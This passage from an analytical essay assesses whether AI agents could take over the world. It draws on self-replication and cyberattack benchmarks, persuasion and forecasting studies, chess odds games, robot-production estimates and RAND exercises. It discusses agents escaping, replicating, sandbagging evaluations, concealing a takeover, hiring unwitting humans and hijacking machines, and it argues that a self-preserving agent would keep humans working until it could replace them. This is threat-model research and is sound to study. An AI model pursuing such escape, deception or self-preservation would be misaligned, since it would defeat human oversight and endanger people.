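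The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agents paid no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose defenders had a 5 percent chance (an invented number) of catching the attacker at each step. The attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19 percent of the time, so a completion rate of 30 percent would fall to about 6 percent. The test therefore shows that the model can carry out a long series of technical steps, but it is much less clear how the model would do against a well-defended bank.

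The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario would need to replicate themselves to spread to other people's machines. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, tests the skills this would take, including getting money and computers, obtaining a model's files and keeping a copy running. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It reached that level on the hardest version of 9 groups. It had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

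Ten attempts is generous, because if they are independent, an agent needs only about a 7 percent chance on each one to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. On the other hand, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. These tests check each part of self-replication separately in simplified settings, whereas an agent in a real escape would have to get every part right while its owner looked for it.

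The third kind of test measures research ability, which AI agents would need to invent new weapons or improve themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, six days to answer it, and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

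The agents had enough engineering skill for the task. They proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers but dropped them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. These reviews found many of the flaws that the human graders later pointed out, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

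Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. However, a second test on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. Blind review also has problems. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in.

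A plan to take over the world looks more like open-ended research than a software task. No program would check whether the agents were on the right track, and they would have to notice a dead end before it exposed them. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe would ruin such a plan, but they may not last. Newsroom America reports that METR rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

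### Why scores do not convert into power

The ratio of two models' horizons doesn't measure their relative ability. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is about 91 times as long as GPT-4's, but this doesn't mean it is 91 times as able. The next table shows why by applying METR's formula to both models, with k assumed to be 0.8 for illustration.

| Length of task for a person | GPT-4 succeeds | Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds | Ratio |
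|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 73% | 99% | 1.4 |
| 1 hour | 9% | 79% | 8.5 |
| 16 hours | 1% | 29% | 26 |

The newer model is barely better at one-minute tasks but 26 times as likely to succeed at tasks that take two working days. None of the ratios is 91. The relevant ratio depends on how long the tasks in a takeover would be and whether the agents could divide them up. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could do them at the same time.

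The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best predict the scores in the data:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The predictions would stay the same if every C and D rose by 100, or if every C and D doubled and every α halved. Epoch therefore has to fix the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The calculation uses no human scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164, which puts Astra ahead but doesn't show how many people either model could replace. The ranking also varies by field. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

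Even comparing gains on the same index is risky. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius. If he is right, the index can be used to rank models but not to say that one improvement was twice as large as another. The logistic formula gives a point a consistent meaning in terms of benchmark scores, but that doesn't establish that a point represents the same amount of useful ability at 160 as at 130.

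METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical error, but not the possibility that points have changed in value. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses that the speed-up is in scores on well-specified tests. Such tests may exaggerate progress elsewhere, because companies can train models most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the acceleration it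 measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, possibly for the same reason.

In the same investigation, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But the rate of progress only doubled, which suggests that the staff overestimated the gain or that much of their extra output did little to improve the models. In either case, 12 is not a suitable value for A in the formula.

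OpenAI figures reported by iXBT can be used to roughly convert agent work into human work. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team. Taken literally, this means six researchers with agents are worth ten without them. Each researcher was running 5.7 agent-days of work a day, where an agent-day is eight hours of continuous work by one agent. Six researchers would therefore run about 34 agent-days of work a day, making up for four missing colleagues. That is eight to nine agent-days for each person's day of work. This calculation rests on people's impressions, and the last few agents each researcher ran probably added less than the first few. It also describes agents that experts were directing. Hostile agents would have to direct themselves, although they might be much better coordinated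 than the separate jobs a researcher runs.

No single ratio of AI to human ability could apply to every skill. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. METR expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all the work people pay for. Results on difficult tests are also uneven. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, and needed about half as many actions per level as people did. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a best score of only 12 percent on *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers chip design, law, biology and eight other fields. Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to tell from that result whether AI is better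 or worse than professionals at these tasks.

### What a benchmark can support

When an agent completes a benchmark task without cheating or having seen the answer, the result gives a lower bound on its ability under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the agent might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. For example, Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that OpenAI had helped to design. A misaligned agent could also fail on purpose to look less dangerous.

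The bound covers only the tasks on the list, and almost none of them involve an opponent. METR's formula has the same form as the contest success function, but uses the horizon divided by the task's length instead of the power ratio. However, people facing an attack would change passwords, disconnect machines and call for help, whereas a programming problem does not get harder when someone notices an agent solving it. Persuasion experiments are a partial exception, since the person being persuaded can refuse.

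Chess ratings show what a measure of relative power might look like. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent of the points, and the prediction works because the ratings come from games between players. A comparable test for AI would put teams of agents against teams of people, for example in a simulated network that one side attacks and the other defends, and the defenders would need AI tools of their own.

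The organisers would also have to vary the size of each team. If 100 agents won half of their contests against 20 defenders, each agent would count as a fifth of a defender at that scale. Repeating the test with 1,000 agents would show whether they could match 200 defenders, or whether the extra agents mostly repeated each other's work. The agents would get one attempt with no practice, and would lose if anyone discovered them before they were ready. The contests would have to last for weeks, so that both sides had time to adapt.

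Even a result from such a test would apply only to the kind of contest tested. An agent that can match ten defenders inside a computer network might be useless at getting a factory to build something.

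## How much advantage greater ability brings

An AI system can be much better than people at a task and gain very little power from it. The task may leave almost no room to improve on what people do, or the people on the other side may have enough money, weapons and workers to make up for being less able. The formula N × A × h × e assumes that doubling ability adds as much power as doubling numbers. Chess is one of the few areas where anyone has measured how much ability can make up for a disadvantage in numbers.

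### Headroom

Headroom is how far performance on a task can rise above the best human performance before it reaches a limit. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays it perfectly. Grace also supposes that forks are already 95 percent as good as they can be, since most of their value lies in having a handle with prongs on the end. An AI designer might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do, but its best possible fork would be only about 5 percent better than today's.

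Very complicated tasks can also leave little room to do better than people. Small errors in measuring the weather grow so quickly that an AI system probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people can.

A little room for improvement can still matter if a plan has many steps. If the success rate at each step rises from 95 to 99.9 percent, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error rises from 36 to 98 percent. An AI agent that is 5 percent better than a person at each step could therefore be almost three times as likely to carry out the whole plan.

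Grace expects a lot of headroom where people use clumsy methods, such as in mental arithmetic, and where thinking time holds up the work. She also expects it in contests, because a player who keeps improving wins more often as long as the opponent can still be beaten. Takeover would be a contest, so this kind of headroom matters most for the power ratio. But this headroom disappears if both sides improve together. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with the same verdicts as before.

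By these criteria, attacking computer networks probably has a lot of headroom, because it is a contest and speed helps. Weapons design may have plenty too, but experiments take time however good the designer is. Planning a takeover would require predicting what governments and companies will do, and chance may limit how well anyone can do that. AI Impacts calls the amount of headroom in strategically relevant tasks an open question, though Grace guesses there is a lot.

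### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect greater ability to bring much less advantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that debates about AI risk rely too much on the concept of intelligence and that power matters instead. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and they think there is no useful sense in which an AI system would be more intelligent than people who also use AI.

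Grace makes a similar point with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from the society he lives in, and Grace notes that geniuses in the same society live much as he does. By one rough estimate she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. If AI agents also depended on society for most of their power, people could limit that power by refusing to let them own property, hold jobs or sign contracts.

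Differences between people may be a poor guide to differences between people and AI systems, which could be far larger. Grace replies that the human range is wide. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach the world champion's level until 1997.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. They also accept that people are slow, which is why a grandmaster working with a chess engine can hardly do better than copy its moves. But they think speed rarely matters this much elsewhere, and that people can build narrow automatic tools for the exceptions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. In many other tasks, they argue, the remaining errors come mostly from chance, and people are already close to the limit. They make two predictions:

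- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The essay describes its predictions as imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. It also leaves out military AI, so it says little about some of the tasks that would matter most in a takeover.

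### Forecasting

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

Chance also limits how good a forecaster's score can be. If a candidate has a 60 percent chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster can expect to score 0.24 on that election, barely better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat the 50 percent strategy by 0.13. They therefore score about 0.12, and because a perfect score is 0, no AI system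 could improve on that by more than 0.12. Nobody knows how much of that 0.12 is due to chance.

AI systems have quickly caught up with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, found that AI had probably matched superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and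 fifth among hundreds of entrants.

The Cup is only a partial test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It covers many subjects besides geopolitics, and its human entrants mostly compete as individuals, not in teams. Luck also affects the rankings. While the tournament was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) counted five AI systems in the top ten. If those ten had been equally skilled, an AI system would have had an even chance of finishing first. The number of entrants also overstates the competition, because many answer few questions. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but only 54 entrants had answered most of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd among those as well.

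"Parity" on ForecastBench means that the results showed no clear difference between AI systems and skilled people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been given, so it may have been mostly copying them. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, which gives it a reason to doubt AI forecasters. *Telling the Future* also warns against reading too much into tournament results, even though its writer has the opposite interest because he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

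Beating the market is a harder test than matching its prices, because traders lose money when they are wrong. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, the company that Telling the Future's writer works with, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in the site's history, but the best results among many traders will always look impressive. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6 percent on $100,000 since June, which is a more typical kind of evidence.

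Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still holds, but by a smaller margin than when they made it. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI systems should now level off slightly above them. If the AI systems' lead keeps growing over the next few years, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that even a levelling off would reveal little about other tasks, because forecasting has unusually little room for improvement.

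AI agents that are only as accurate as humans could still have an advantage, because they can work faster and in greater numbers. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take the paper's writer a week. If a week is 40 working hours, the model is 80 times as fast, and an AI company can run thousands of copies at once.

But someone planning a takeover would mostly need conditional forecasts, such as what a government would do if the planner shut down its banks, rather than forecasts of whether the government will fall. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. The events in such a plan are also rare, so there is little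 past evidence to learn from.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more worrying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again.

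The researchers gave the human persuaders a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics. Each debater did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

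| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

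The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

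This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who identify speed as an important human limitation. It also counts against them, because they expected speed to be irrelevant in most areas, and here it was enough to beat world champions. But the debaters could not use AI or paste in prepared text during the conversations, so they were not the AI-assisted people Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

The experiments barely test the prediction about self-interest. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. In the fourth experiment, participants were asked to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, three times the increase of about 7 pence that professional canvassers achieved. But people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier experiment in which participants could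 give up £20. A proper test would involve asking people to do something that seriously harmed them, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation seems unlikely to create a lasting follower, though nobody has tested what months of regular conversations would do.

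An AI agent that could talk to enough people might find helpers without being very persuasive, but it would also risk being reported. In an invented example, if an agent asked a million people for illegal help, and one in ten thousand agreed while one in a hundred told the police, it would have 100 helpers and 10,000 reports against it. Better persuasion would help most if it let the agent recruit the same number of helpers while approaching far fewer people.

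### Chess with missing pieces

Forecasting and persuasion experiments compare how well people and AI systems do from roughly equal starting positions. In chess, a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some pieces, which makes it possible to measure how much ability it takes to make up for fewer resources.

Chess players use Elo ratings to measure ability. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

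Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. This is the contest success function with m = 1, if a player's power is 10^(rating/400). A lead of 400 points means ten times the power and an expected score of 91 percent.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses these ratings to argue that superintelligence has limits. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, has an estimated rating of about 3500. A pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, and the essay takes a queen to be worth ten pawns, or about 2,000 points. AlphaZero without its queen should therefore play at about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 could expect to score 99.7 percent against it, even though AlphaZero would easily beat any grandmaster in an ordinary game.

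The blogger titotal, an amateur player with a rating of about 1100, tested a similar claim in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing Stockfish, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. Titotal could expect to win about one in 1.3 million ordinary games against it. But when Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mainly by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Each exchange made the extra queen more important and left Stockfish with fewer ways to set traps.

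Winning was much harder when Stockfish's handicap was smaller. Titotal won two of four games when Stockfish was missing both bishops, but needed about 50 games to win once when Stockfish was missing a rook. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so for most of the opening titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms. Extra resources can therefore be of little help to a side that loses before it can use them.

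These results make Stockfish look even weaker than the queen calculation predicts. A player rated 1100 should score only 9 percent against an opponent rated 1500, but titotal scored 90 percent. Nobody had trained Stockfish to play without a queen, though, and it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. An engine missing its queen would lose to a perfect opponent whatever it played, so this method gives little preference to complicated positions where a human would probably go wrong.

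Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions of it for games with missing pieces, against a model of how strong but imperfect humans play. This training makes the engine much stronger in such games. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated the rating a person would need to break even with these versions on the chess site Lichess, in games with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move. Titotal's rating for fast games on the same site is 1200.

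| Missing from the engine | Human's extra material | Titotal's win rate against Stockfish | Lichess rating needed to break even with Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 8% | 0% | 3200 |
| Rook | 15% | 2% | 3050 |
| Two bishops | 18% | 50% | No estimate |
| Queen | 30% | 90% | 2550 |

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, had a rating of 3131 on this scale. Kaufman concluded that even Carlsen would lose a match of such games if Leela played without a knight, but that perhaps the five best players in the world would beat it if it played without a rook. Without a queen, Leela should lose to a typical international master, officially rated 2400, and beat a typical player rated 2300. Its rating without a queen is therefore about 2350, 850 points above what the queen calculation predicts. A 2500-rated grandmaster could expect to score about 70 percent against it, instead of the 99.7 percent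 implied by that calculation.

Leela has played several grandmasters while starting without one of its knights. It beat Anish Giri and Awonder Liang by large margins in games with three minutes per player. Liang did better with ten minutes, winning one game and drawing another. In games with 15 minutes per player, Leela beat Alex Lenderman with 19 wins, 3 draws and 2 losses. Lenderman, who is rated about 2500, started playing too quickly after ten games, so the score probably exaggerates the difference. Taken literally, the score implies that Leela played at about 2800 without the knight, close to Carlsen's official rating of around 2850. Leela also beat the grandmaster Joel Benjamin in a game with an hour per player.

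Specialised skill can therefore make up for more missing material than people had thought possible. Kaufman recalled that ten years earlier, the best engine playing without a knight was about equal to typical grandmasters in fast games. He wrote that people would have taken it as a joke if anyone had suggested an engine might one day do the same without a queen. By 2025 he thought engines had nearly done so. Predictions about the effect of a missing queen were wrong by hundreds of rating points, even though chess has simple rules and centuries of records. Estimates of how much ability AI agents would need to overcome armies and governments should be far less certain.

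There is still a limit to how much greater ability can make up for. An engine with only a king loses to almost anyone, and an engine's advantage shrinks when people have more time to think. Leela also needed an enormous number of practice games to get this good. AI agents could study human behaviour and run simulations, but they could not rehearse a takeover in the real world.

### What chess leaves out

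Titotal argues that humans with a large enough advantage in resources could defeat a more intelligent AI, just as an amateur with an extra queen can beat Stockfish. He is right that greater ability does not guarantee a win. But he acknowledges that the equivalent advantage in a real conflict would have to be much larger than 30 percent more people, because human generals have often won when heavily outnumbered.

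Players in the real world have options that chess players lack. Both chess players see the whole board and must move when their turn comes. AI agents could hide that a contest had started and avoid a fight until they were stronger. A reader of titotal's post objected that a malevolent AI would not announce itself when it was weakest. AI agents could also trade for what they lacked or win allies among people. A chess engine that starts without its queen can get another only by moving a pawn across the board while its opponent tries to stop it.

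Humans could also get help from other AI systems. Titotal chose his own moves, but someone with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would almost certainly beat Leela. He suggests that a less intelligent AI system that people can control might help them defeat a much more intelligent one. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people using AI as a tool. The approach depends on the AI's advice being honest, which people would have trouble judging if they could not check the moves themselves.

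AI agents could also start at a far greater disadvantage than a chess engine playing without its queen, which still has about three quarters of its opponent's material. Agents discovered early might have only a few rented servers, while the rest of the world had armies, factories and power stations. Titotal notes that such agents would still rely on humans for electricity and computers, and that even superior intelligence would find it hard to stop a missile already heading for their servers.

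## What AI agents could do in the physical world

AI agents produce text, code and other signals, which a person or a machine has to act on before they change anything outside a computer. In the formula N × A × h × e, e stands for this physical effect. AI agents could increase it by hiring or persuading people, taking over machines that computers already control, or getting robots built.

### Hiring and persuading people

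People already do all the physical work that AI agents would need, and an agent with money could hire them over the internet. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI workers earn money and find human allies, relies on this.

The number of people an agent could hire depends on its budget. If each employee cost $50,000 a year, an agent with $1 million could employ 20 people for a year. A million employees would cost $50 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. An agent that had just escaped would therefore start with a small staff, while one that managed a large company for its owners would already be directing thousands of people.

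The employees wouldn't have to know about the plan, because it can consist of many jobs that each look ordinary. But each additional employee makes discovery more likely. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of noticing the plan and reporting it, the chance of exposure would be about 10 percent with 100 employees and 63 percent with 1,000.

AI could also make human workers more productive by telling them exactly what to do. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before anyone has built capable robots. It predicts that AI will bring ordinary manual workers up to or beyond the level of the best ones, but that regulation and the limits of people's ability to adapt would slow this down. Tenfold seems optimistic, since even a perfectly instructed builder has to wait for materials to arrive and concrete to set.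 The gains would go to whoever employed the workers, including armies and police forces.

### Taking over existing machines

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments on security, has studied what hostile AI could do with robots already in use. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) point out that self-driving cars, drones and household robots far outnumber the American government's civilian and military staff. If many of these machines shared a security flaw, they might be "one software update or hack away" from working for an attacker.

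However, counting robots overstates the danger, because most can do very little. About two thirds of the robots made in 2025 were wheeled, and most of those were vacuum cleaners. As Vermeer and colleagues note, a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Most robots also lack the computing power to run a large AI model, so an agent would have to control them by radio, and defenders could try to cut the connection. Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving robots only the abilities their jobs require and allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station.

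Water and electricity systems also run on computers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which 10 to 16 participants played senior advisers to the American president. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack turned out to be the work of AI agents that had spread through the world's computers and controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI, so an attacker could gain time by hiding its identity.

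The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread everywhere, so the exercises are evidence that the American government is unprepared, but not that AI agents could spread that widely. Hijacked machines are also more useful for disrupting a society than for running one. AI agents could cause chaos by switching off a power grid, but they would have to keep power on in the parts that supply their own data centres.

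### How fast people could build robots

General-purpose robots would let AI agents do much more in the physical world. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that this happens at the end of 2027 and that demand is then almost unlimited. The last two columns of the table give yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

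| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible, but harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | No estimate | No estimate |
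| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | No estimate | No estimate |

The doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable of these. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

Denain and Rivière reached their estimates in two ways. They first looked at how quickly factories responded to past surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 during it. For Soviet tanks, the factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the cases most like robotics, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Quadruped robot production already grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so a similar surge would raise this to between 3.2 and 5.1. The same method gives 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030.

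The lower figures in the table account for possible production bottlenecks. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them.

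Parts are a tighter limit than buildings. The scarcest are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs about six reducers of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million a year:

3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Reaching even this limit would mean diverting every planetary reducer from its current use. Denain and Rivière think that suppliers could increase production 10 to 30 times if demand suddenly surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each. Most other parts are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras made worldwide each year.

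Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is far more optimistic about production. He thinks manufacturers could make a billion humanoid robots a year, possibly within five years, by converting car factories. Todd assumes costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. Ten doublings from about 10,000 robots a year would raise production to about 10 million a year and cut the cost of each robot from $100,000 to about $11,000.

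A billion robots a year is at least a hundred times as many as Denain and Rivière consider plausible, and would take 2,000 times the world's present output of planetary reducers. Todd's comparison with cars shows that industry handles enough material for that many robots, but not that suppliers could make these gears in time. Denain and Rivière's estimates are more convincing for the first few years because they are based on a count of the parts.

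Their estimates could be too low, because they assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't help make robots. *The industrial explosion* argues that a fully automated robot economy could double in size about once a year using existing physical technology. If humanoid production doubled every year from 10 million, it would reach a billion in under seven years. But all these forecasts depend on robots becoming able to do most manual jobs, so if that takes until 2035, the growth will start later too.

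### Dependence on human workers

AI agents that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because they need electricity and people operate the power stations and repair the grid. A post on the AI Impacts blog, replying to Yudkowsky's scenario of everyone on Earth suddenly dropping dead, therefore calls murdering all humans "suicide" for the AI.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing their own population without human labour. Such systems could maintain and repair themselves even if a plague killed all humans.

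Chips would be especially hard to make without people. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists the stages of production, from design software and materials to manufacturing, memory, packaging and server assembly. At several stages, the world depends on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan is central to making the most advanced chips. AI agents could not make up for losing one stage by being better at the others.

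Suppose that 20 million people, an invented figure, keep the power stations, chip factories and data centres running, along with the mines, railways and workshops that supply them. If each humanoid replaced one person and never broke down, manufacturers would need 1,250 years to build enough of them at the 2025 rate of production, 40 years at the highest rate that the supply of reducers now allows, and two years at 10 million robots a year. Automating everything the robots and factories depend on would be harder than automating robot assembly, since replacing the 120,000 assembly workers would take only about 1 percent of a year's output at that last rate.

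An AI agent that wants to survive its own takeover has a strong reason to keep people alive and at work until it can replace them. An agent that didn't care about surviving would have no such reason, but most goals are easier for an agent to achieve if it stays in operation.

This dependence may be weaker than it looks, because AI agents would need much less to survive than to keep the whole industry going. One percent of the AI chips running at the end of 2025 is about 160,000 H100-equivalents. By the earlier conversion from Epoch AI's figures, those chips could run 2.4 million digital workers, and a single power station could power them. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year (again an invented figure) and none were replaced, about 60 percent would still work after ten years. A few thousand robots might be enough to maintain a refuge housing these chips if it had solar panels and a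 large store of spare parts.

AI agents in that position could survive for years but not grow, and they would be easy to attack if any organised human force remained. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI would depend less on chip factories and huge data centres if capable systems needed fewer resources. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, so the smallest workforce that could keep dangerous agents running is probably shrinking.

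### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer also led the best-known attempt to work out whether AI could kill everyone, published with Lathrop and Moon at RAND in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. His Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, describes the project. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and counted a disaster only if nobody survived.

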